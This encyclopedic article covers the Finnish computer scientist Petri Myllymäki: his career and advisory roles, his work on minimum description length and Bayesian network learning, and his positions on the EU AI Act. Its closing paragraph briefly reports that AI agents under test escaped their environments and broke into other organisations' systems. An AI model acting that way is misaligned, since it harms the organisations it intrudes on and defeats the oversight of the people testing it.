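# Petri Myllymäki on AI Governance and Trustworthy AI

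## Myllymäki's career and role in Finnish AI policy

Petri Myllymäki (born 1962) is a Finnish computer scientist and a professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at the University of Helsinki. From 2016 to the end of 2025 he directed the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), which the university runs jointly with Aalto University. He has also been vice-director of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). He sat on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN Secretary-General formed in October 2023 to advise on AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI).

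Myllymäki has publicly argued that AI needs ground rules, that these rules should leave research free, and that the United Nations is the right place to work on them because it can include every country. Each position sounds moderate on its own, but they are harder to combine, since a rule strict enough to bind companies may also restrict university laboratories, and countries may agree on very little when all of them take part. His own statements on these questions are fairly few. He co-signed some of the writing that carries his name, and the institutions he helped to run have issued positions that he may not share in every detail.

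### Career

Myllymäki took his doctorate in 1995 and has been a professor since 2003. He works on probabilistic machine learning and co-founded a Helsinki research group in the field, Complex Systems Computation (CoSCo). By 2017 he was leading the group and was academic coordinator of Data to Intelligence, a national research programme on big data, according to NordForsk's conference biography, *Petri Myllymäki*. He has more than 150 scientific articles and over 6,700 citations, according to his own University of Helsinki web page, *Petri Myllymäki, Ph.D., Docent of Computer Science*.

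The same page lists six start-ups that he co-founded: Ekahau, BayesIT, Cloud'N'Sci, Sightful, Etsimo and Sprint.ai. An FCAI page from about 2019 includes Etsimo and Ekahau, which makes software for designing Wi-Fi networks, among its examples of research spin-offs. It adds that many of the centre's researchers found companies and stay on as part-time employees or advisers. Neither page gives Myllymäki's current stake, if any, in the six companies. His long experience in industry is relevant background to his comments on how regulation affects companies.

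Myllymäki became director of HIIT on 1 August 2016. He succeeded Samuel Kaski, an Aalto professor of computer science who had just received a five-year state-funded research professorship, as Aalto University's *Petri Myllymäki new HIIT director* reported. HIIT provides resources for joint work between the two universities, so the job was in academic management and gave him no formal say in policy. He no longer holds the post. HIIT announced that Juho Rousu, an Aalto professor, would be director from 1 January 2026 to 31 July 2030. Several online biographies, including Myllymäki's own, still call him director.

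As of March 2026, the University of Helsinki's *Petri Myllymäki, Professor* still listed him as a professor in the computer science department, with affiliations to HIIT, FCAI and CoSCo.

### FCAI and its successor

FCAI began work at the start of 2018. Its founders are Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT, the state-owned applied research institute. That year it won a place in the flagship programme of the Academy of Finland, the state research funder now called the Research Council of Finland. Few applicants get flagship status, which the funder gives to large research clusters for their scientific quality and likely effect on society.

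The two flagship grants make up less than a tenth of FCAI's total budget, which Aalto University's *Significant boost for AI research from the Academy of Finland* put at €250 million over eight years. The first grant was a little over €8 million for four years from January 2019, and the second, for a term that runs to the end of 2026, was up to just over €11 million. In 2019–20 the flagship share was about 3%, according to FCAI, and over 90% of the flagship money went on hiring researchers. The rest of the budget is a large portfolio of projects. Two foundations, one of them set up by the Finnish technology industry, also gave a million euros of private money, as reported in Aalto University's *Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence and research groups from Aalto received €1.4M*.

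FCAI is closer to an umbrella organisation than to a single institute with a budget of a quarter of a billion. Any AI researcher at the three founding organisations may take part, and the flagship grant pays for a common core.

The Research Council of Finland's *FCAI* page lists three aims for that core: data efficiency, understandability, and trust and ethics. Data-efficient AI learns well from comparatively little data. Understandability means that the people who work with a system can follow what it does. The third aim covers what European policy calls trustworthy AI, which people can rely on because it is lawful, respects rights, protects privacy and can be explained and checked.

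The aims partly reflected a judgment about where a small country could compete. Finnish firms mostly sell to other firms, and a company that makes industrial machines does not have the data of a search engine. A 2019 government report, which FCAI quoted with approval, praised the centre for working on such small-data problems. Myllymäki made a similar case for Europe when the centre received its flagship award. He rejected the common view that the United States and China had already won, saying that "the game is only just beginning" and that Europe's best prospects lay in understandable and trustworthy AI that uses data effectively. He also argued that a centre like FCAI would help keep the best people in Finland. His arguments concerned industrial strategy as well as ethics, and he made them as vice-director of a centre built around the same aims.

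The FCAI page from about 2019 names three contacts for prospective research partners: Kaski for fundamental AI research; Myllymäki for "AI across fields", presumably the use of AI methods in other disciplines; and Tua Huomo of VTT for applied research and short trials of whether a method works on a partner's problem. Kaski directed FCAI from its early days and still signed its end-of-year letter as director in FCAI (2025). By then he also directed ELLIS Institute Finland, a new research institute on Aalto's campus. Myllymäki directed HIIT, not FCAI, though some descriptions of him may confuse the two posts.

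In addition to his formal position at FCAI, Myllymäki is project manager of two grants from the flagship programme, according to the University of Helsinki's research portal. One involves 21 other researchers and the other 16. Both run to 31 December 2026, when FCAI's second term ends. Like nearly every senior academic in the field, he therefore has a direct professional interest in how Finland funds AI research.

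A new flagship, FCAI-X, follows FCAI, whose flagship status was not renewed automatically. The Research Council of Finland's *New RCF call for applications for Finnish Flagships being prepared for 2026* (2025) describes plans for a single call in 2026, open on equal terms to flagships whose funding was ending and to new applicants, with funding to start on 1 January 2027. In November 2026 the council chose six flagships, including one on AI expertise, according to its *Suomen Akatemia valitsi kuusi uutta lippulaivaa* (2026). That flagship is FCAI-X, which Aalto University coordinates and which will develop new AI methods, according to the university's *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa* (2026). Whether Myllymäki is involved in FCAI-X is unconfirmed.

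### Advising the Finnish government

Myllymäki took on several policy roles while he was vice-director of FCAI. When Sirpa Paatero was Minister of Local Government, she set up an expert group on AI and digitalisation. Myllymäki received a permanent seat, and two others from FCAI received non-permanent seats: Sasu Tarkoma, a professor who led FCAI's work with a flagship on 6G networks, and Jaana Leikas, who chaired FCAI's ethics board. The group had an advisory role, and ministers and parliament made the decisions. FCAI's *Politics* page lists Heikki Mannila, then president of the Academy of Finland, as the group's chair. Mannila thus led a group that included FCAI members while heading the agency that paid FCAI's flagship grant. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a country of under six million people with few AI professors.

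He was also on the steering group of AuroraAI, a Ministry of Finance programme that tried to use AI to guide people to the public services that fit their situation in life. A steering group oversees how a programme proceeds, so it is closer to the decisions than an expert panel, but the programme still belonged to the ministry. He also had a role in AI 4.0, through which the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment wanted to speed up the use of AI in companies, especially smaller ones. Myllymäki has done expert work for parliament as well, where committees hear specialists and then write their own reports, so his role there was also advisory.

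A seat on an expert group is evidence that a government wanted a person's knowledge, but none of these roles shows how much Myllymäki influenced policy. That would require evidence of a decision that changed because of what he said.

FCAI also addressed the government directly in the same years. In 2019 it urged the incoming cabinet to invest in research talent, remodel research funding and encourage companies to spend on AI. Those were the centre's views as an institution, and Kaski spoke for it. Kaski also joined the Research and Innovation Council, an advisory body that the prime minister chaired. Myllymäki mostly served a level lower, in groups concerned with particular programmes or with digital policy.

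### The board of CSC

One of Myllymäki's Finnish posts does come with decision-making power. Since 2021 he has been on the board of CSC – IT Center for Science, the non-profit company that runs Finland's supercomputers for research and hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer. The state owns 70% of CSC, and Finnish universities and other higher education institutions own 30%. According to CSC's *Governance* page, the owners elect the board for a year at a time, and the board deals with strategy, the budget and significant investments. His seat looks current, because the page lists a director who joined in 2026 and gives the pay set by that year's general meeting. The page also calls him vice-director of FCAI, but this is weak evidence that he still is, because the page has the out-of-date line about HIIT. An ordinary board member gets €1,100 a month and €600 per meeting, or €16,200 a year with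 the minimum of five meetings.

Myllymäki's seat on CSC's board has become more important with the growth of AI. CSC coordinates the European consortium behind the LUMI AI Factory, which offers computing power, data and expert help to AI developers in companies and universities. According to CSC's *Report of the Board of Directors & Financial Statements 2025* (2026), investments of over €600 million in the AI Factory and a quantum computer are due to come into use in stages during 2026 and 2027. CSC's turnover in 2025 was €79 million. Much of the new money is European and comes with partners from other countries, so no Finnish board controls it alone. The seat still gives Myllymäki a role in governing the supply of computing resources that AI researchers, including his colleagues, badly need. Tua Huomo of VTT, his counterpart for applied research at FCAI, is also on the board.

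### European networks

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of machine-learning researchers that aims to keep top-level AI research in Europe. Myllymäki is one of its Fellows, and in November 2025 he was director of its Relations Area, according to ELLIS's *Organisation* page. The area has committees for public affairs, for corporate relations and sponsorship, and for entrepreneurship and venture capital. The ELLIS board makes the network's main decisions and works with the area directors on strategy. The board that ELLIS (2025) presented in October of that year includes Kaski but not Myllymäki.

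Members of the AI, Data and Robotics Association (ADRA) elected Myllymäki as one of its research-side directors, according to *The AI, Data and Robotics Association*, a notice from the Spanish robot maker PAL Robotics. ELLIS and four other European organisations founded ADRA in May 2021 as the private side of a partnership with the European Commission under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Its member companies, universities and research institutes work with the Commission on the direction of research in AI, data and robotics, as ADRA's *About Us* page explains. The association can propose priorities, but the EU institutions decide what to fund. ADRA's *Board of Directors Nomination* page set new elections for 20 May 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether Myllymäki kept his seat.

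ADRA's partnership belongs to Cluster 4 of Horizon Europe, which covers digital technology, industry and space. Myllymäki's own biography lists the ADRA board and Finland's national expert group on Cluster 4 in the same sentence. For a time, then, he was helping to lead an association with an interest in that funding while also being one of the experts Finland consulted about it. Governments often want this, because the people who know a funding programme best are usually the ones who apply to it, and nothing suggests that he acted improperly in either role. But his institutions stood to gain from both research freedom and research money, which is relevant to his views on them. He was still on ADRA's board when he was appointed to the UN advisory body on AI, according to ADRA's announcement, *Prof. Petri Myllymaki joins High-level United Nations Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

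## Research and views on explainable AI that needs less data

Much of Myllymäki's research concerns the basic machine learning problem of how complicated a model should be, given the data. The summary on his University of Helsinki page begins with regularization, a family of techniques that keep a model from becoming more complicated than its data justify. For example, he co-wrote a 2007 paper on measuring a model's complexity and a 2006 paper on learning networks of related variables. Both deal with tables of data, not text or images.

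### Overfitting and the shortest description

A model overfits when it matches chance patterns in the data it learned from, and so predicts new data badly. Suppose a coin lands heads six times out of ten. A model with an adjustable probability of heads fits these tosses best at 60%, slightly better than a fair-coin model does. But six heads in ten is an ordinary result for a fair coin. Adding an adjustable parameter never makes the best fit worse, so fit alone cannot show which model is better.

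The information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed the minimum description length (MDL) principle as a way to choose between models. Any regularity in data can be used to describe the data more briefly, so the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting the model's own flexibility as part of the length.

In *A linear-time algorithm for computing the multinomial stochastic complexity* (2007), Petri Kontkanen and Myllymäki worked on the case where each of n observations falls into one of K categories. The description length in bits is then:

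−log₂(best-fit likelihood) + log₂ C(K,n)

The best-fit likelihood is the probability of the observed sequence when the category probabilities match the observed frequencies. C(K,n) is the sum of the best-fit likelihoods of all possible sequences of n observations. A model that can fit almost anything has a large C, so its penalty is large.

For two coin tosses, the sum has four terms. Two heads have a best-fit likelihood of 1, because a coin that always lands heads fits them perfectly, and the same is true of two tails. Each mixed sequence has a best-fit likelihood of ¼. The sum is therefore C(2,2) = 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5, and the penalty is log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits. The total code length is 0 + 1.32 = 1.32 bits for two heads and 2 + 1.32 = 3.32 bits for a head then a tail. A fair-coin model with no adjustable bias uses one bit per toss for every sequence.

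| Result | Cost of fit | Charge for flexibility | Adjustable coin, total bits | Fair coin, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, head | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2 |
| Head, tail | 2 | 1.32 | 3.32 | 2 |
| 9 heads in 10 | 4.69 | 2.22 | 6.91 | 10 |
| 6 heads in 10 | 9.71 | 2.22 | 11.93 | 10 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 970.95 | 5.33 | 976.28 | 1,000 |

With six heads in ten tosses, the adjustable coin saves 0.29 bits through better fit but incurs a 2.22-bit penalty for its flexibility, so the fair coin is the better model. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the saving rises to 29 bits and the penalty only to 5.33, so the adjustable coin is better. MDL is therefore not a reason to prefer small models or small data as such, because more data can justify a more complicated model.

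The hard part is computing C. With ten categories and 1,000 observations there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Direct computation takes exponential time, as Kontkanen, Wettig and Myllymäki (2008) noted in *NML Computation Algorithms for Tree-Structured Multinomial Bayesian Networks*. The 2007 paper avoids the sum with a recurrence:

C(K+2,n) = C(K+1,n) + (n/K) · C(K,n)

With a single category, only one sequence is possible, so C(1,n) = 1. For two observations, C(3,2) = 2.5 + (2/1) · 1 = 4.5. Summing directly gives the same result, since the three matching pairs count 1 each and the six mixed pairs count ¼ each.

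For ten categories and 1,000 observations, a computer first finds C(2,1000) from a sum of 1,001 terms and then applies the recurrence eight times. The total work grows in proportion to n + K. Kontkanen (2009) explained in *Computationally Efficient Methods for MDL-Optimal Density Estimation and Data Clustering*, a doctoral thesis that Myllymäki supervised, that the group's first efficient method, from 2003, took time that grew with the square of n, and that a 2005 improvement was prone to numerical errors. Mononen and Myllymäki later cut the work further in *Computing the Multinomial Stochastic Complexity in Sub-Linear Time* by dropping terms too small to affect the result. For a million observations and 16-digit precision, their formula needs about 8,500 terms.

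Speed matters because choosing a model requires computing this quantity many times. Kontkanen and Myllymäki used it to decide how many bars a histogram should have and where to put their edges. Kontkanen credits Myllymäki with the idea of applying MDL to clustering, where the number of groups is unknown, and reports that the method did especially well on small samples. The recurrence covers only simple categorical data. For tree-shaped networks of variables, the exact methods that Kontkanen reviewed take time that grows exponentially with the number of values a variable can have.

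### Finding the best Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows between variables show which variables depend directly on which. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for each combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. People can inspect the arrows and tables, so such a model is easier to explain than a neural network. Networks with arrows pointing in different directions can fit the same data equally well, so an arrow does not prove that one variable causes another.

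Overfitting is a problem here too. According to *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on structure learning, scoring networks by fit alone always favours a network that connects every variable to every other. The usual scores therefore penalise complexity. Even then, the search is hard because the number of possible networks grows very rapidly as variables are added.

In 2006 Silander and Myllymäki, in *A Simple Approach for Finding the Globally Optimal Bayesian Network Structure*, described a method that is certain to find a best-scoring network. It needs a score that is a sum of separate scores, one for each variable and its parents. The steps are:

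1. Score every variable with every possible set of parents. With n variables there are n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ such pairs.
2. For each variable and each set of candidate parents, find the best parents within the set. The answer is either the whole set or the best choice from a set with one candidate fewer, which the program has already worked out.
3. For each subset of the variables, find the best last variable, meaning one with no arrows to the others in the subset.
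4. Take the best last variable out of the full set, then the best last variable out of what remains, and so on. Reversed, this gives a best order.
5. Go through that order from the start and give each variable its best parents from those before it.

Step 3 relies on the fact that a Bayesian network has no loops, so at least one variable must have no outgoing arrows. If that variable is removed from the best network, what remains must be the best network for the other variables, since otherwise a better one could replace it and raise the total score. To solve a set of three variables, the program tries each as the variable with no outgoing arrows, adds the score for its best parents to the known best score for the other two, and keeps the highest total. It works up from small sets to the full set in this way.

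This takes far less computation than trying every order. With 29 variables there are about 9 × 10³⁰ orders but only 537 million subsets. The computation still grows exponentially, because each extra variable doubles the number of subsets. Silander and Myllymäki's program needed 2ⁿ⁺² bytes of memory for n variables, or 16 gigabytes for 32, and they gave 32 variables as the practical limit. With 40 variables it would need over four terabytes. The running time grows roughly as n² · 2ⁿ⁻².

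Their largest demonstration used 29 variables describing 194 countries and their flags, and took about ten hours on four dual-core computers. They also ran an ordinary greedy search, which makes one improving change at a time, for two hours without finding the best network. The guarantee therefore had some practical value for small problems.

The "best" network is the one that rates highest on the chosen score, and Silander and Myllymäki acknowledged how much that choice matters. On yeast data with nine variables, they could get any number of arrows in the "globally optimal" network by changing one setting of a popular score, though this required absurdly extreme values. On 155 hepatitis records, the best network under that score had a variable with 13 parents, while under another common score no variable had more than two. Even if each of the 13 parents had only two values, there would be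 8,192 combinations to learn from 155 records. A search that finds the highest-scoring network can therefore still produce an overfitted one. More recent tests of *KG-SoftMAP* (2026), a learning method that adds prior knowledge to sparse data, suggest that the setting matters less within a sensible range, since moving it between 0.1 and 10 changed the accuracy score by less than 0.09 on three standard networks.

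The 2007 recurrence helps with this weakness. Each row of a variable's probability table is a small categorical data set, like the coin tosses above, so the MDL penalty can be computed for each row and the penalties added up. Roos, Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki proposed this approach in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning using Factorized NML Universal Models*. The score has no such setting to tune, but *Empirical evaluation of scoring functions for Bayesian network model selection* points out that it can differ between two networks that express the same dependencies.

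The exact method is still in use. *An Efficient Procedure for Computing Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2024) describes it as simple, effective and widely applied, and presents a version that handles 28 variables entirely in memory, avoiding the delays of disk storage. The limit has risen little despite eighteen years of faster hardware, because the computing resources required by all known methods still grow exponentially in general. In *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning*, Ganian and Korchemna (2026) proved that the problem becomes manageable in special cases, for example when the possible links between variables come close to forming a tree.

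### What Myllymäki has said about AI's direction

In 2018 Myllymäki spoke in Brussels at a conference on EU innovation held by Science|Business, a news and events company. FCAI's *The next AI generation will be the big revolution* quotes him as saying that current AI worked "remarkably well" in some narrow environments when it had a lot of data. He also considered the technology to be in its infancy, and a black box because there was little or no way to know how a system had reached its answer. He said the next generation would be "the big revolution."

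HIIT's *Prospects and challenges of AI discussed in a conference* attributes to Myllymäki a more specific forecast that the next wave of AI would be more transparent, explain itself and judge its own uncertainty better. FCAI's account then promotes "Real AI", the centre's slogan for its own research aims, which include data efficiency, but this part is FCAI's commentary on the talk.

Myllymäki argued for AI that needs less data in *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* (Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022), a book for the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future. The book has 20 authors, and he wrote only the introductory chapter, jointly with Heikki Ailisto, a research professor at VTT. In that chapter, they wrote that raising the number of parameters (a neural network's adjustable values) to hundreds or thousands of billions does not directly lead to more general AI. They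 gave the example of a program that can beat the best professional at the board game go but cannot play any other game, let alone drive a car.

They also thought that growth would make existing problems worse. Larger networks would be harder to understand. The need for huge data sets would favour technology giants, often at the expense of privacy, and the cost of computing would favour them too. Energy use was already reaching an alarming level. They concluded that the next generation of AI must reach good results with less data, computing and energy.

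At a University of Helsinki panel in 2023, Myllymäki was wary of ChatGPT, which had come out nine months after the committee signed its foreword. According to the University of Helsinki's *ChatGPT and the University panel at the Datafication Research Festival*, he described such systems as unintelligible and warned that people are easily fooled by an illusion of intelligence, meaning and emotion. He worried that private companies were taking over the production of science, and he and the ethicist Jaana Hallamaa both raised the unknown costs of using such tools. He was less worried about plagiarism, since students have always been able to get someone else to do their work.

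According to the same summary, Myllymäki stressed that people should consider large language models separately from AI. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 chapter, which treats machine learning as an important part of AI, because language models are plainly a form of machine learning. He may only have meant that AI is a much wider field than chatbots, which would be a fair point.

By 2024 he was describing AI's growing demand for resources as a fact that small countries had to deal with. "When everything demands more data, more compute, more resources", he said in FCAI's *Even the digital world needs rules*, small players such as Finland "naturally need to be clever". He called AI that needs less data and energy a cornerstone of FCAI's research. His papers on MDL and Bayesian networks clearly fit this view, but they don't explain it well, since his public arguments are about cost, privacy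 and the power of large companies.

### Scale or data efficiency

Myllymäki was right in 2018 that a revolution in AI was coming and that the systems of the day were a poor guide to it, but so far he has been mostly wrong about what kind of revolution it would be. It came largely from models trained with far more data and computing power, and these models are less transparent than the ones they replaced. A chatbot can give a fluent reply when a user asks for its reasons, but the reply may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

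The 2022 claim about parameters has held up less well. A single large model can now write, translate, program and interpret images. *Large Language Models Without HPC?*, a 2025 lecture from the Flemish supercomputer centre VSC, gives a simple explanation. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text. Doing this well takes grammar, word meanings and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so one objective teaches many skills, even though the task looks as narrow as choosing a move in go. The lecture also suggests that building such models without high-performance computing would be very difficult.

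Ailisto and Myllymäki could defend their claim only by pointing to the word "directly", since general-purpose models required better training methods and vast quantities of text as well as more parameters. That defence is accurate about the wording, but a reader in parliament would have come away expecting scale to yield better narrow tools, and it yielded much more than that. Their statement about the next generation uses "must", which makes it a demand rather than a forecast, so later events cannot refute it.

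Their list of problems has held up better. Aalto professor Ville Kyrki says in the university's *House of AI* that current AI requires very large amounts of data, which often only companies have. The university's *Keys to growth* adds that many popular AI tools work well only in conditions that resemble their training data. That is a serious limitation for makers of port cranes or mining equipment, whose machines operate in conditions that no public data set covers.

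Tuukka Ruotsalo, an associate professor at the Finnish university LUT, told LUT (2025) that progress through sheer computing power may have reached its limit, because doubling the resources "no longer produces proportional gains". But diminishing returns slow progress only if developers stop adding resources or finding better methods. They did neither, and models kept improving quickly during 2026.

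Methods closer to Myllymäki's own research have also improved. *Scalable Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks by Learning Algorithm Ensembles* (2025) describes a way to split a large problem into parts and combine several learning algorithms. On data with 10,000 variables, it was usually 30% to 225% more accurate than similar methods that use a single algorithm, and it also worked with 30,000 variables. However, it doesn't guarantee finding the best network, and a diagram of 30,000 variables is too large to take in at a glance, which makes the result harder to explain. *KG-SoftMAP* comes closer to learning from little data because it uses existing knowledge to fill some of the gaps. Its search took under 15 seconds in every test, with up to about 200 variables and at most four parents each. Both methods are useful in medicine or industry, where the data come in tables and people want to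 see which variables depend on each other. They don't compete with language models, and their progress is little evidence of whether a small-data method could match one at writing or programming.

The choice between scale and data efficiency is also less stark than the 2022 chapter suggests. FCAI's *Research Program 3 (R3)* includes few-shot learning, in which a system learns a new task from a handful of examples by drawing on other sources of data. Large pretrained models are very good at this. A firm that adapts one needs little data of its own, because somebody else has already paid for the large-scale initial training. This makes capable AI affordable for Finnish companies with few examples, but it also leaves them dependent on whoever trained the original model, which is the concentration of power that Ailisto and Myllymäki warned about.

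## Views on European AI regulation

Myllymäki has commented on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, banning a few, requiring measures such as documentation and human oversight for a longer list of high-risk uses, and leaving most others unregulated. Myllymäki supported the aim from the start, but objected to the definition of AI and, later, to the law's possible effects on research.

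### The 2021 statement to parliament

On 14 June 2021 Myllymäki alone signed a statement for the Finnish parliament on behalf of FCAI. He called the draft's definition of AI useless for its purpose because it listed branches of the field without defining any of them. One branch, covering statistical methods, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation, includes much of his own research. He thought the definition could not be fixed because the field changes quickly and methods once considered AI become ordinary software.

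He also questioned why the rules should depend on the technology. The draft gave the impression that a company could build a banned system as long as it did not count as AI. Social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or characteristics, can use very simple methods. Conventional software can also be unreliable and hard to understand, even after decades of development. He proposed defining an AI system as any computer system usable for a banned or high-risk purpose.

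This is a pure form of technology-neutral regulation, in which rules govern uses and effects without naming particular techniques. It would close the loophole, but the word "can" makes the definition very broad. Even a spreadsheet would be covered, because it can rank job applicants. A general-purpose model can do so many tasks that it would nearly always fall under the definition, even if its developer gave it away. Myllymäki presumably meant systems that people build or use for the listed purposes.

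He also asked more practical questions, such as whether a search engine was an "essential" service and who would set up the promised regulatory sandboxes, where developers can try out AI under supervision. He worried about cost and delay, but complained that certain lobby groups were exaggerating and even distorting the draft's weaknesses.

Two parliamentary committees heard Myllymäki in person that year. Nine days after his statement, the Transport and Communications Committee's *Valiokunnan lausunto LiVL 17/2021 vp* (2021) recorded expert advice to define AI broadly enough to cover every technical solution for a given use. The committee also insisted that the final law allow scientific research. The advice closely resembles Myllymäki's proposal, but the committee had heard 16 experts and did not say who gave it. The government also already favoured technology neutrality.

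In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 37/2021 vp* (2021), the Constitutional Law Committee asked for clear and precisely limited bans, but it considered discrimination and legal protection the most important problems. It also wanted Finland to remain free to set stricter rules for AI in the public sector.

### The August 2023 article

By August 2023 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament had each adopted a version of the AI Act and were negotiating the final text. Ailisto, Myllymäki and Aleksi Kallio, who managed the AI and data analytics group at CSC, then jointly published an article of recommendations, which Aalto University reprinted as *Next steps for the EU's AI Act*.

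They preferred the Council's definition, which covered complex systems that use machine learning or approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge. They argued that almost any system with some autonomy might count as AI under the Parliament's wording. The narrower definition would also let member states keep their own laws on other computer systems, such as Finland's law on automated decisions in public administration.

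In the 2021 statement, Myllymäki called it a misconception that conventional systems are simple and very different from AI. Two years later he put his name to an article arguing that a narrower definition of AI would cover the areas most likely to pose risks and leave out systems that do not pose them. The two positions are hard to reconcile. The most likely explanation is tactical, since the negotiators were choosing between existing drafts and the Council's was the clearest. The article still recommended technology-neutral rules, but for future laws.

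The three wanted the regulation to exclude research and development and non-professional use, as the Council's version did. They wrote that regulation must concern "only the final products and services, not the underlying research". They also worried that duties for general-purpose AI would apply to developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify.

They asked for a line between allowed and banned uses that companies could understand, and for certification that was predictable, quick and affordable, especially for small firms. They wanted the EU's various laws on the data economy to fit together. They also called for investment in skills, data and computing.

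All three worked for organisations that could expect a share of that investment. In 2021 Myllymäki had described FCAI's lack of permanent funding as especially worrying. The argument is still reasonable, because small companies also need supercomputers and people who know how to use them, which a good law alone does not provide.

### How the final Act compares

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. Its definition covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This is closer to the Parliament's wording than to the Council's. But the Act's preamble lists the Council's two families of techniques as ways to make such inferences, and it excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The three therefore got much of the substance they wanted, though not the wording.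 Under the Act, a Bayesian network learned from data counts as AI, but a benefits calculator that follows fixed rules normally does not.

The loophole Myllymäki described in 2021 remains. The Act bans social scoring by AI systems, so someone who scores people with a simple handwritten formula is subject only to other laws.

On research, the Act largely follows the article. It contains two separate exclusions:

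- It does not apply to AI systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- It does not apply to research, testing or development on any AI system or model before its release on the market or its entry into service. Testing in real-world conditions falls outside this exclusion.

The Council's draft had excluded research and development without the limit on real-world testing. The Act allows such tests of high-risk systems under conditions that include an approved plan and, normally, participants' informed consent. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users, as the article had asked.

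The negotiators did include general-purpose models. Developers who put them on the market must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are mostly exempt from the documentation duty. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, even if the models are open source. The article's worry about open source was partly justified, but a university group that releases a modest model has few obligations.

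There is also a good argument for these duties that the article did not address. A small firm that builds a product on somebody else's model cannot find out how the developer trained it or what tests it failed. If the law regulated only the final product, the small firm would carry the whole burden instead of the large developer. That would be hard to reconcile with Ailisto and Myllymäki's 2022 complaint about the power of technology giants. General-purpose models are also a problem for technology-neutral regulation, since a law that classifies systems by their use is hard to apply to a model with no particular use.

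The Act's list of banned practices is short, but the line between banned and permitted uses is less clear than the three had hoped. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Just after the bans took effect, the Commission published well over a hundred pages of guidelines to explain them.

Developers may certify most of the listed high-risk uses through self-assessment. To do so, they need technical standards that turn the general requirements into specific checks, but these standards were late. In *Ten steps to make the AI Act an EU success story*, the German MEP Axel Voss called the law complicated and asked the EU to simplify compliance.

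The various laws also do not fit together neatly. At an event described in FCAI's *Navigating AI legislation* (2024), the legal researcher Béatrice Schütte explained that AI developers must also comply with laws on personal data, data from connected devices, online platforms and digital markets. Myllymäki seems to have had similar concerns about clarity. *Finnish Internet Forum 2024* (Länsipuro, 2024) reports that "Professor Pauli Myllymäki" of the University of Helsinki, probably a mistake for Petri, raised the Act's different possible interpretations at a panel in June 2024.

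### The 2024 interview

In December 2024, with the Act in force, Myllymäki sounded more positive. He told FCAI that Europe was right to have the AI Act and its laws on data, digital services and digital markets. He said people had to stop pretending that society's normal rules do not apply in the digital world. He hoped Europe could regulate "without harming innovation", but considered ground rules necessary for an equal and democratic playing field.

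The two positions are mostly consistent. In the 2023 article, he and his co-authors accepted rules for products and services, and in the interview he did not call for rules on research. In 2023 they were trying to change a draft, so they concentrated on its faults. In 2024 he was discussing global governance, for which Europe's laws were a useful example. He did speak less starkly about the danger to innovation in 2024. The article had included a warning that the Act's obligations might "kill all AI innovation in Europe" without the research exclusion, whereas in the interview he only hoped to avoid harming innovation. The final text, which contained the exclusion, may have reassured him, though he did not say so.

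He added that even the United States was slowly following Europe. That soon looked doubtful at the federal level, because President Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025.

### The law in December 2026

The Act applies in stages. According to the accountancy firm BDO's *EU AI Act*, the bans took effect in February 2025 and the transparency duties were due to become enforceable on 2 August 2026. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

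Most of the high-risk duties were also due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *EU AI Act work in progress and the pressure is building* explains that the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 in response to complaints about legal uncertainty and practical difficulties. Under the proposal, the duties would have to start by December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and by August 2028 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules.

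The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, is now in force. According to Hannes Snellman, it ties the high-risk timetable to the availability of standards and other support, extends simplified duties for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and gives more companies access to regulatory sandboxes. Finland was preparing its own sandbox law in June 2025, when the University of Helsinki commented on a draft in *Lausunto* (2025). Myllymäki had asked who would set up the sandboxes. Under the 2024 Act, national authorities do so within a framework set by the EU.

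The delay supports what the 2023 article said about predictable certification, because companies could not prepare properly for requirements whose technical details did not exist. It is much weaker evidence that the Act kills innovation, since the duties most likely to burden ordinary companies do not yet apply. Simpler rules also need not mean fewer rules. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* argues that simplification should make the rules more precise, with clear responsibilities and consistent procedures, which is close to what Myllymäki asked for in 2021.

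### AI agents and the research exclusion

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing because of its research exclusion.

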